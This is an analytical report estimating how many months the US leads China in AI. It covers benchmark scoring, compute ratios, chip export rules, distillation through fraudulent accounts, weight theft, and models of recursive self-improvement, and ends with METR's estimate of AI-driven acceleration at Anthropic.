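News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 percent, which it called the lowest on record, but Stanford's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). These percentages evidently come from different scales, and none can be converted into months. When two models both score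 close to 100 percent on a test, the gap between their scores must be small, however long the weaker model took to get there.

### How to calculate a lag

CAISI first puts all models on one scale, using a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the method assumes that

chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. This method keeps easy tests from hiding a difference between models. On a mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, but on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored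 78 percent. Over all the tests, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task.

The usual way to get from a score to a number of months is to look up when the leading country first reached the follower's present score. V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so V4 is eight months behind. But that is the lead at a level of ability America passed long ago. What a slowdown would use up is the time China still needs to match the best American model, and estimating that takes a forecast:

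lead = age of the US model + (US score − Chinese score) ÷ Chinese points per month

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, scores 161 on Epoch AI's index, according to scaling01. It was 3.3 months old when Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared with a score of about 155.5. Moonshot had been gaining about 14 points a year, so it needed nearly five more months to reach 161. That makes the US lead over Moonshot at that level a little over eight months. Using trend lines, scaling01 estimates the lead at 8.6 months over Moonshot, 8.8 over its rival Z.AI and 11 over Chinese models as a group.

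The 90 percent range for Kimi K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Each point corresponds to a little less than a month, so the uncertainty in this score alone shifts the estimated US lead by almost four months.

### Hidden models and flattering tests

A comparison of released models omits those that companies have not yet released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that date, Moonshot would match it after ten months instead of 8.6. The blogger thinks that American companies were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026 because of legal uncertainty about the models' hacking abilities, and that more thorough safety testing adds perhaps another month to the true lead. If so, a rule that delays only the release of models makes the American lead look smaller than it is.

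Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, though they have had less reason to hold them back. Moonshot said it would publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of announcing the model.

Companies also choose which results to publish. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about two months behind the American frontier rather than eight. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. According to scaling01, 24 of them test agents or vision, none tests hacking, biology or long documents, and none is a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, a serious mathematics test, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. American companies also pick flattering tests, but the practice helps Chinese companies more, because good results on a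 few tests can make them appear to have caught up.

CAISI's figure also depends on how it weights tasks, since it counts hacking, where Chinese models are weak, as much as software engineering. The lag is shorter for everyday office and programming work. On an index by the company Artificial Analysis, which leans towards such tasks, scaling01 found Kimi K3 less than two months behind. A bank choosing a chatbot might reasonably use that number, but eight months or more is the better guide for someone worried about cyberweapons or automated AI research.

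### What the compute ratios count

Published estimates of the compute ratio include 5, 9, 10, 11 and 31, mostly because the people who made them counted different things.

Three of the estimates are based on installed chips. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the US had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. Parrack and Alexander compared all the AI compute in each country. Parrack put the ratio at 9 to 1 in October 2026, and Alexander had put it at 10 to 1 on Astral Codex Ten a year earlier.

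The ratios of 11 and 31 compare only the chips each country was expected to add in 2026, and both come from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). IFP expected American chip companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, Nvidia's flagship chip at the time, and three-quarters of them, or 5.17 million, to go to American customers. It expected Chinese companies to make the equivalent of 167,000, which gives the ratio of 31. If smugglers diverted 4 percent of American output, China would gain another 276,000, more than doubling its supply, and the ratio would fall to between 11.2 and 11.7, which Alexander rounds to 10.

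The older and newer figures for installed chips are compatible. If the US had five times as much compute as China at the end of 2024 and has since added chips at 11.5 times China's rate, the ratio would reach 9 once the American stock had grown to a little less than five times its size at the end of 2024. That much growth in two years is plausible, but the estimates differ too much in method to prove that this happened.

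Even for the same year, the ratio depends on how one measures computing power. In December 2025, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* gave a range of 21 to 49 for new chips, again with no exports or smuggling. Nvidia's Blackwell chips calculate three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, a speedup that the chips available to China mostly lack. The ratio is 49 if AI companies can make full use of this speedup and 21 if they can't.

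None of these ratios accounts well for rented chips. A Chinese company can train models on Nvidia chips it rents in Malaysia, but those chips don't count toward China's installed compute. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that a firm in Johor was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba. Counting chips by country therefore overstates American companies' lead over Chinese companies in the compute they can use.

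### Why nine times the compute is not worth more

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). At that rate, the formula at the start of this report translates nine times the compute into an 18-month US lead, twice the lead measured in the tests.

Most of the difference in compute disappears when comparing companies instead of countries, because a company trains on its own chips, not its country's. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had between 5 and 10 percent, and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. Google alone had as much as all of China. But US compute is split among many more companies than China's, and other Chinese companies have more than DeepSeek. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times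 as much compute as its Chinese counterpart.

| Ratio | What it compares | Lead it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Installed AI chips in the two countries, 2024 | 13 months |
| 9 | All AI compute in the two countries, October 2026 | 18 months |
| 3.5 | A leading US company and a Chinese counterpart, October 2026 | 10 months |
| 1.5 to 2 | The largest US project and a single Chinese national project, as AI Futures Project imagined them for 2027 | 3 to 6 months |

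Ten months is close to the estimates from benchmarks. Any remaining difference may come from Chinese engineers getting more out of each chip or learning from American models. The last row assumes that China gathers two-thirds of its chips in one project while American companies keep competing. The AI Futures Project expected China to be three to six months behind in that case, and the formula gives the same answer.

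The lead in months, estimated from benchmarks, is the right figure to compare with the length of a delay. The national ratio matters more for Parrack's argument that the US could rebuild a lead after using it up.

### How chip policy moves the ratio

IFP's two reports estimated how different export policies would change the ratio for chips added in 2026. The B30A is a half-size Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, and the H200 is the best chip of the previous generation.

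| Policy for 2026 | US compute added ÷ Chinese compute added |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 |
| No exports, with 4 percent of US output smuggled | 11.2 to 11.7 |
| Unlimited H200 sales | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| Moderate B30A sales | 4 or a little less |
| Very large sales of the B30A and similar chips from other US companies | 0.9 |

Large sales of either chip would reduce the ratio to about 2 or less. The range for the H200 is wide because it depends on how many chips China would buy and whether American companies can use 4-bit calculation. IFP argues for strict controls, but its production figures come from outside analysts, and the arithmetic is easy to check.

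The US chose something between these scenarios. Trump refused to sell Blackwells to China, but in December 2025 his administration decided to allow H200 sales. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that under a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, the government reviews such sales case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Sellers also have to show that the processing power going to China will not exceed half of what they ship to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

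That cap could be very loose. If it counts every AI chip that American customers buy, and China bought the maximum allowed, the ratio for new chips would fall to about 1.9, based on IFP's production figures. If it counts only chips of the H200's class, the cap is much tighter, since Americans increasingly buy newer ones. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* criticizes the current controls for not protecting America's relative advantage. Parrack's ratio of 9 suggests that China had bought far less than that maximum by October.

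In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Chinese companies could still rent these chips. In November BIS (2026) announced a rule against such rentals, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council.

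The rule took effect on November 19. It requires a licence for chips in any data center, or group of linked data centers, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The largest American clusters have more than 100,000 chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

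People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects 12 months or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely. If each release still improved on the last by about as much as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast, and the five months of work that Kimi K3 needed to match Mythos Preview would take ten. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. American safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model.

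These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cutoff. Washington could grant licences generously, and Chinese companies could spread their work over many small data centers or buy more H200s. Still, some data center operators in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, which suggests they expect the rule to matter. A six-month delay to a Chinese release is longer than the time the US would lose to a 60 to 90-day waiting period, by Lifland's estimates. One chip rule could therefore offset a fairly strict safety rule, at least for a while.

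### What Huawei can make

In 2026, Chinese companies could not make enough chips, which left China more dependent on American policy. IFP collected forecasts that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents that year, or 1 to 2 percent of American production. IFP's revenue assumptions imply that Nvidia accounts for about 60 percent of American production, or roughly 4 million B300-equivalents, so Huawei's output would be 1.5 to 4 percent of Nvidia's.

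Huawei's individual chips are weaker too. Hudson Institute, a think tank, says Nvidia's best are five to eight times as powerful and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei does not plan to have a chip that matches Nvidia's H200 until late 2027. But a company can make up for weak chips by linking more of them together, so the number it can get matters more.

Two manufacturing problems keep that number low. Between 5 and 20 percent of Huawei's AI processors reportedly work, compared with perhaps 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's Blackwells. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that China had hardly begun to produce. IFP calculated that China's 2026 output of this memory would be enough for 55,000 B300-equivalents. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts had taken apart by October 2025 contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled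 before the US tightened its controls. Once the stockpiles run out, Huawei's production could fall even as Chinese factories improve.

### Is the lead growing or shrinking?

The US lead seems to have shrunk between early 2025 and the summer of 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have been four months behind closed models on average since January 2026. The Decoder reports that British government testers estimated the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

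But the lag in months can shrink even if the gap in capability does not. The same open-weight models were eight points behind on the index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier normally rises by 14 points a year, so a follower improving at that rate would need almost seven months to gain eight points. The lag was only four months because the leading companies had gained those points unusually fast.

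The growth rates of individual companies also suggest that China will not catch up if they last. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic gains 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while Z.AI gains 16 and Moonshot 14. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but that index stops at 100, so the leaders' gains shrink as they approach the limit. A few model releases could change any of these trends.

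If the trend lines hold, Moonshot will match Mythos Preview around December 23, 2026, and Z.AI will match it around December 31. Z.AI's date looks optimistic because GLM-5.5 has been delayed. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 in November, so China has more to catch up with than it did in July. The US lead had probably stopped shrinking by the end of 2026, and may have begun to grow, because the compute ratio was higher than in 2024 and rented chips were harder to get. A US decision to allow Blackwell sales to China could reverse that within a year or two.

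### If advanced AI arrives in the 2030s

This assumes that decisive progress happens soon. AI Futures Project expects China to make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the US enforces its export controls as poorly as it did in 2025, and in the late 2030s if the US enforces them well and extends them to equipment and components. It thinks a slight American lead in 2027 could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 with poor enforcement, while a strong lead could last until 2035 or beyond with good enforcement. The group concedes that China would be in a strong position if AI did not begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s.

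In IFP's projections for 2025 and 2026, the supply of new chips to American customers grows about 1.9-fold a year. If that continued, Chinese output would have to grow about 3.3-fold every year to match American supply in 2032, or 2.75-fold every year to match it in 2035. IFP reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to raise its output of processors for Huawei 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026. Such growth is much easier from a tiny base, and the extra processors are useless without memory. Sustaining it for nine years would be remarkable, though American supply may not keep growing 1.9-fold a year either.

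After China's yearly chip output caught up, its total stock of chips would take a few more years to do the same. A safety rule that delayed a dangerous level of AI ability from 2028 to 2029 would leave most of the American compute advantage in place, but a delay from 2030 to 2035 could still erase much of it. The difference would come mainly from China's chip factories, so stricter controls on the machines and memory they need would preserve more of the lead over such a period than a lighter safety rule would. IFP recommends banning the sale to China of the lithography machines it uses for its most advanced chips, and enforcing the existing limits on high-bandwidth memory more tightly.

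## How much China's progress depends on American progress

A US slowdown uses up less of the lead if it delays Chinese companies too. The passed-on share of a delay is the time China loses divided by the time the United States loses, so

loss of lead = US delay × (1 − passed-on share)

If American companies lose two months, and half of that delay passes on to Chinese companies, the Chinese companies lose one month. The American lead then shrinks by one month.

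In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone planning a slowdown should care more about how large the gap between American and Chinese AI would become than about how large it is today. They divide Chinese AI ability into a part that comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the US. The US-derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. But smuggled Nvidia chips would work just as well during a US slowdown. If chips made up most of what China got from the US, China could depend heavily on the US and still lose little time.

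Four other channels do depend on what American companies build. Slowing research affects each of them differently than keeping finished models private.

| Channel | If US research slows | If US companies finish models but don't release them |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Better models to copy from arrive later | Chinese companies can copy only the last released model |
| Theft of weights | Thieves find weaker models | Theft still works and is worth more |
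| Copied methods | There are fewer new methods to copy | Methods still leak through staff and hacking, but less through papers |
| Imitation of products | There are fewer new products to imitate | Imitators have to wait, unless the company announces what it has built |

### Distillation

A Chinese team can ask an expensive American model a hard question once and train on the answer many times. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an early case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen.

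The practice has since grown enormously. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank report from October 2026, collects Anthropic's accusations that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million of them to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

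Nathan Lambert, who builds open models in the US, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or fragments of text. He thought this was enough to improve the later stages of a model's training, but that DeepSeek had obtained too little to matter.

It is harder to say how much the copying helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers the best estimate, a guess that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one of the reasons.

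If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a twofold saving in compute is worth about six months and a threefold saving about nine. Losing distillation altogether would therefore set Chinese companies back by roughly the whole American lead, but a slowdown would not take distillation away. Chinese companies would keep the answers they had already collected from American models and could collect more. They would miss out only on the improvements to those models that the slowdown delayed.

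American officials consider distillation decisive. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of making it "the core" of their strategy, according to CyberScoop. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls it essential, above all for step-by-step reasoning. Helen Toner, who heads a security research center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks it is unlikely to be the primary factor (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Anthropic could not put a number on the benefit, though one of its staff called it "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.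 Chinese companies clearly want American models' answers, since they have sent millions of queries, but that doesn't prove the answers account for their progress.

The best technical reason to doubt the officials is that many of the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks with checkable answers, so another model's attempts are of little use. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that data distilled from another model mostly gives a model a good start before this training. DeepSeek showed early on that it could do without that start when it trained one version of its R1 model by reinforcement learning alone. That version was less efficient and slightly odd, but it could reason.

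According to the post, Chinese companies would soon replace answers from American models with work by Chinese experts. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, written after visits to most of the leading companies, also describes losing access as a temporary setback. China has few good suppliers of training data, but building such an industry is much easier than building advanced chip machines. According to the blog, only independent companies such as Moonshot badly need to distill, because a giant like Alibaba has data from its other businesses. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures, in which Alibaba made almost two-thirds of the exchanges.

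Moonshot's Kimi K3 may show what happens when American companies restrict access to an ability. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the model excelled at front-end coding but was about six months behind in cyberattacks. Any customer can buy front-end coding from American companies, but they refuse many requests related to cyberattacks and restrict their strongest models. Perhaps Moonshot fell behind in cyberattacks because it could not buy enough access to copy that ability, although it may simply have cared less about hacking.

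### Theft and imitation

Stealing a model's weights would give China the whole model at once. Toner notes that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, which makes the theft difficult but possible. She lists three known breaches, none of which involved a frontier model's weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. A Google employee, Linwei Ding, copied files about the company's AI chips, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. Krishnan, on Strange Loop Canon, doubts that espionage or stolen weights drive Chinese innovation.

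If China did steal every new American model, nearly all of a US delay would be passed on to China, since a model that America finished two months late would reach China two months late. A slowdown would then barely shrink the US lead, but the US would have little lead to begin with. The AI Futures Project argues that the US might even be further ahead at the most dangerous levels of ability if it slowed down and used the time to secure its models.

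A stolen method can be much smaller than a stolen model. Toner says a valuable secret might fit in a single sentence, and researchers carry such secrets with them when they change jobs. Rivals can also work out a method from a finished product. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. In biology, a small academic team nearly reproduced Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. Epoch AI cites both cases and suggests that knowing something is possible makes others try harder.

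A company can give that encouragement without releasing a model to the public. Anthropic let only selected partners use Mythos Preview, so Chinese companies could not distil it, but they still knew what to aim for. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

Copying an idea still takes work. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.AI use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has evidently not replaced research. Krishnan adds that Chinese products lag further behind American products than Chinese models lag behind American models, which suggests that imitation has limits for products too.

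American companies also copy Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. According to an analyst in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026), Chinese companies made attention, a central calculation in language models, about ten times more efficient. American companies could keep borrowing such ideas during a slowdown, which would help them hold their lead.

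Some safety rules would give China more to copy. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the results and most of the code they produce with the compute they reserve for safety research. Publication would discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety work, since they would be giving it to competitors, including Chinese companies.

### Building on the newest American model

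Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI progress, argues that a follower does not have to repeat the leader's work. Suppose an American company uses its first model to build a second, and the second to build a third. A rival that gets hold of the third model can use it to build a fourth, and would then be ahead despite having built only one model itself.

American companies could prevent this by using their best models internally and selling weaker ones, or by limiting how much outsiders can use their models. Those defences fail if someone steals the weights. The follower also needs enough chips to train the next model. That training would take months, in which the leader would normally build a better model. During a slowdown the leader might not, so Whitfill's argument is strongest when American companies stop their research but keep selling their newest models.

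A waiting period like the one in SB 27 could have the same effect, since a company could sell a new model before using it for frontier research. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because the public would have time to react before the model sped up AI research. But a Chinese company with fraudulent accounts could use the model for its own research from the first day, while the American company that built it had to wait. Anthropic says Chinese companies already use American models this way. They would probably struggle to run thousands of copies as researchers undetected, so the benefit might be modest. Still, a waiting period should delay China less than a research compute cap that delayed American companies by the same amount.

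### How large is the share?

The AI Futures Project put the US lead at four to eight months in August 2026, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. China would therefore make only four to eight months of its usual progress in that year. This implies a passed-on share of one-third if the lead is eight months and two-thirds if it is four. The group did not explain how it arrived at a year.

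Anthropic also thinks that Chinese companies depend heavily on America. It predicts an American lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington stops both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* forecasts a longer lead, measured in years, if China also loses access to chipmaking tools. Neither forecast shows how much of a slowdown at American AI companies would carry over to China, because such a slowdown would not change its supply of chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

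Krishnan thinks Chinese innovation is largely China's own, and mentions its lead in electric cars, solar panels and 5G. Success in those industries is weak evidence about language models. But he and the AI Futures Project disagree less than they seem to, because he denies only that theft explains China's progress. The group's argument relies mainly on distillation and American algorithms, which Chinese companies can get without breaking into anything.

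The history of the gap doesn't show how much China depends on copying American models. A country that relied on copying would trail at a fairly steady distance, roughly as China has since 2023, but so would one that did its own research with a steady fraction of America's compute, which is Epoch AI's explanation. However, the gap on Epoch AI's index grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 that November, according to SCSP. American models were on sale throughout, so copying did not let China keep pace. It seems likely that China would not fully match an American slowdown either.

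| Passed-on share | Lead lost to a four-month US delay | US delay that would use up an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 8 months |
| One-third | 2.7 months | 12 months |
| One-half | 2 months | 16 months |
| Two-thirds | 1.3 months | 24 months |

One-third is a reasonable working figure for a slowdown in research. The evidence on reinforcement learning suggests it could be lower, while undetected theft could make it higher. The figure may also rise as China gets closer to the US. Epoch AI points out that a follower can nearly catch up by copying but needs its own innovations to pass the leader, so Chinese companies might close most of the gap quickly and then slow down.

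### What China might do on purpose

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek believes in superintelligence, but there is little public evidence that China's leaders expect it soon. Their published policies are mostly about using AI. In January 2026, eight government agencies issued a policy package for AI in manufacturing that encourages distillation to make models cheap enough for factories. Epoch AI sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that Beijing is becoming more interested in artificial general intelligence. Krishnan warns that China's stated goals often differ from those it pursues.

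Even if Beijing wanted to exploit an American slowdown, it would struggle to speed up quickly. Anthropic reports that the top Chinese companies call the shortage of compute a main constraint, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.AI, has said that the gap with America may be widening. More money would not soon produce more chips, although Beijing could pool the ones China already has.

China might instead slow down too, out of concern for its own safety. The head of its Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI risks, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. But Chinese companies have done less about safety than American ones. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025.

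Amodei's September essay was a poor test of whether China would reciprocate, because it asked for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China. China's commerce ministry called it proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder. He warned against fearmongering and called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Neither ministry offered to slow down or threatened to speed up.

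Some Chinese commentators did not believe the slowdown would happen. "No company will actually slow down," the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). He thought American companies wanted others to slow down while they kept going. Until it could check what the Americans were doing, a Chinese government that took this view would have no reason to hold back its own companies.

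### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping's September summit led to a regular dialogue on AI and the hotline for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

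None of these commitments limits how fast either country trains new models or how much compute it uses. For now, a US slowdown would delay China only through existing connections between the two countries' companies.

The two governments have discussed distillation with even less result. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the copying could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. An effective crackdown would lengthen the American lead, but it would also make an American slowdown affect China less. If it raised the lead from 8 months to 12 and cut the share of an American delay that passes on to China from one-third to zero, the US could lose exactly a year before China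 drew level, the same as without the crackdown.

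## What recursive self-improvement does to a lead

A six-month lead puts American models further ahead of Chinese ones when AI is improving faster, and the pace of improvement may soon change a great deal.

### Steady growth and growth that feeds on itself

Suppose that AI capability grows at a constant exponential rate *g*, and that China follows the same path as the United States with a lag of *L*. Capability here means something that one can sensibly multiply, such as training compute times software efficiency. Then

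US capability ÷ Chinese capability = exp(*gL*)

If capability grows 4.2-fold a year in both countries, as training compute has, a six-month lead keeps American AI about twice as capable as Chinese AI, in ten years as well as now. A US delay of *D* reduces that ratio to exp(*g*(*L* − *D*)), where *g* is the continuous growth rate and *L* is the original lead, so a two-month delay would reduce it from about 2 to 1.6.

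With recursive self-improvement, the growth rate rises too, because better AI does faster research. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to capability, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes three months and the one after that six weeks. The whole endless series is over within a year. In symbols,

capability ∝ 1 ÷ (*T* − *t*)

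where *t* is the present date and *T* is the date at which the formula runs to infinity. China's date is *T* + *L*, so the ratio between the countries is (*T* + *L* − *t*) ÷ (*T* − *t*). The table shows this ratio for a six-month lead.

| Months before *T* | US capability ÷ Chinese capability | The same, after a two-month US delay |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
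| 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 7 | 2.3 |

The lead is six months in every row of the middle column, but the American advantage grows from 25 percent to sevenfold. An analyst who measured the lead only in months would miss that growth.

The delay also makes the American date two months later. One month before the new date, American AI would be five times as capable as Chinese AI, compared with seven times without the delay. It would still be ahead because, as under steady growth, a delay changes the order only if it is longer than the lead.

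Recursive self-improvement makes losing the lead matter far more. Suppose the US leads by six months and delays by eight, while China keeps to its schedule. Under steady growth, Chinese AI ends up about 1.3 times as capable as American AI and stays there. If AI speeds up its own improvement, Chinese AI is three times as capable one month before China's date, and the ratio is still rising. Estimates of the present lead run from about five to eleven months, so an eight-month delay could lose the lead in either case.

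A lasting cut in speed has a less obvious effect. If a rule reduces the American growth rate to a fraction *s* of what it would have been at each level of capability, the *R* months remaining until *T* become *R* ÷ *s* months. The US then arrives first as long as

*s* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *L*)

If the US had a six-month lead and one year to go, its research could slow to two-thirds of normal speed before China caught up. With three months to go, it could slow to one-third. A rule that begins late can therefore be much stricter without making the US lose the race, because it would slow research for less time.

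### Ceilings and overtaking

No real quantity reaches infinity. At some point a shortage of chips, electricity, data or good ideas slows the growth, and followers can catch up. Suppose *T* is a year away but progress stops at 100 times today's American level. The US would hit that ceiling about four days before *T*. Chinese AI would then be only about twice as good as American AI is today, so the gap would be roughly fiftyfold. Six months later China would hit the same ceiling and close the gap.

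In this example, American AI is more than ten times as capable as Chinese AI for about five and a half months. A two-month US delay would shorten that period to a little over three months. So a delay shorter than the lead can still matter, at least to someone who wants to use the period of superiority. The example doesn't show whether a country could make its lead permanent in that time.

The formula also assumes that both countries improve in the same way. A country that starts later but improves faster can overtake the leader, and this happens sooner if better AI speeds up AI development. Suppose Chinese AI is half as capable as American AI today but is improving by 10 percent a month, while American AI improves by 8.3 percent. At constant rates, China would catch up in about three and a half years. If each country's growth rate instead rises in proportion to its own capability, China would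 catch up in less than nine months.

China would need some reason to improve faster, though, such as a better research method, pooled chips or an American slowdown.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models.

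METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

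The result depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The result also depends on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace.

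METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other AI developers.

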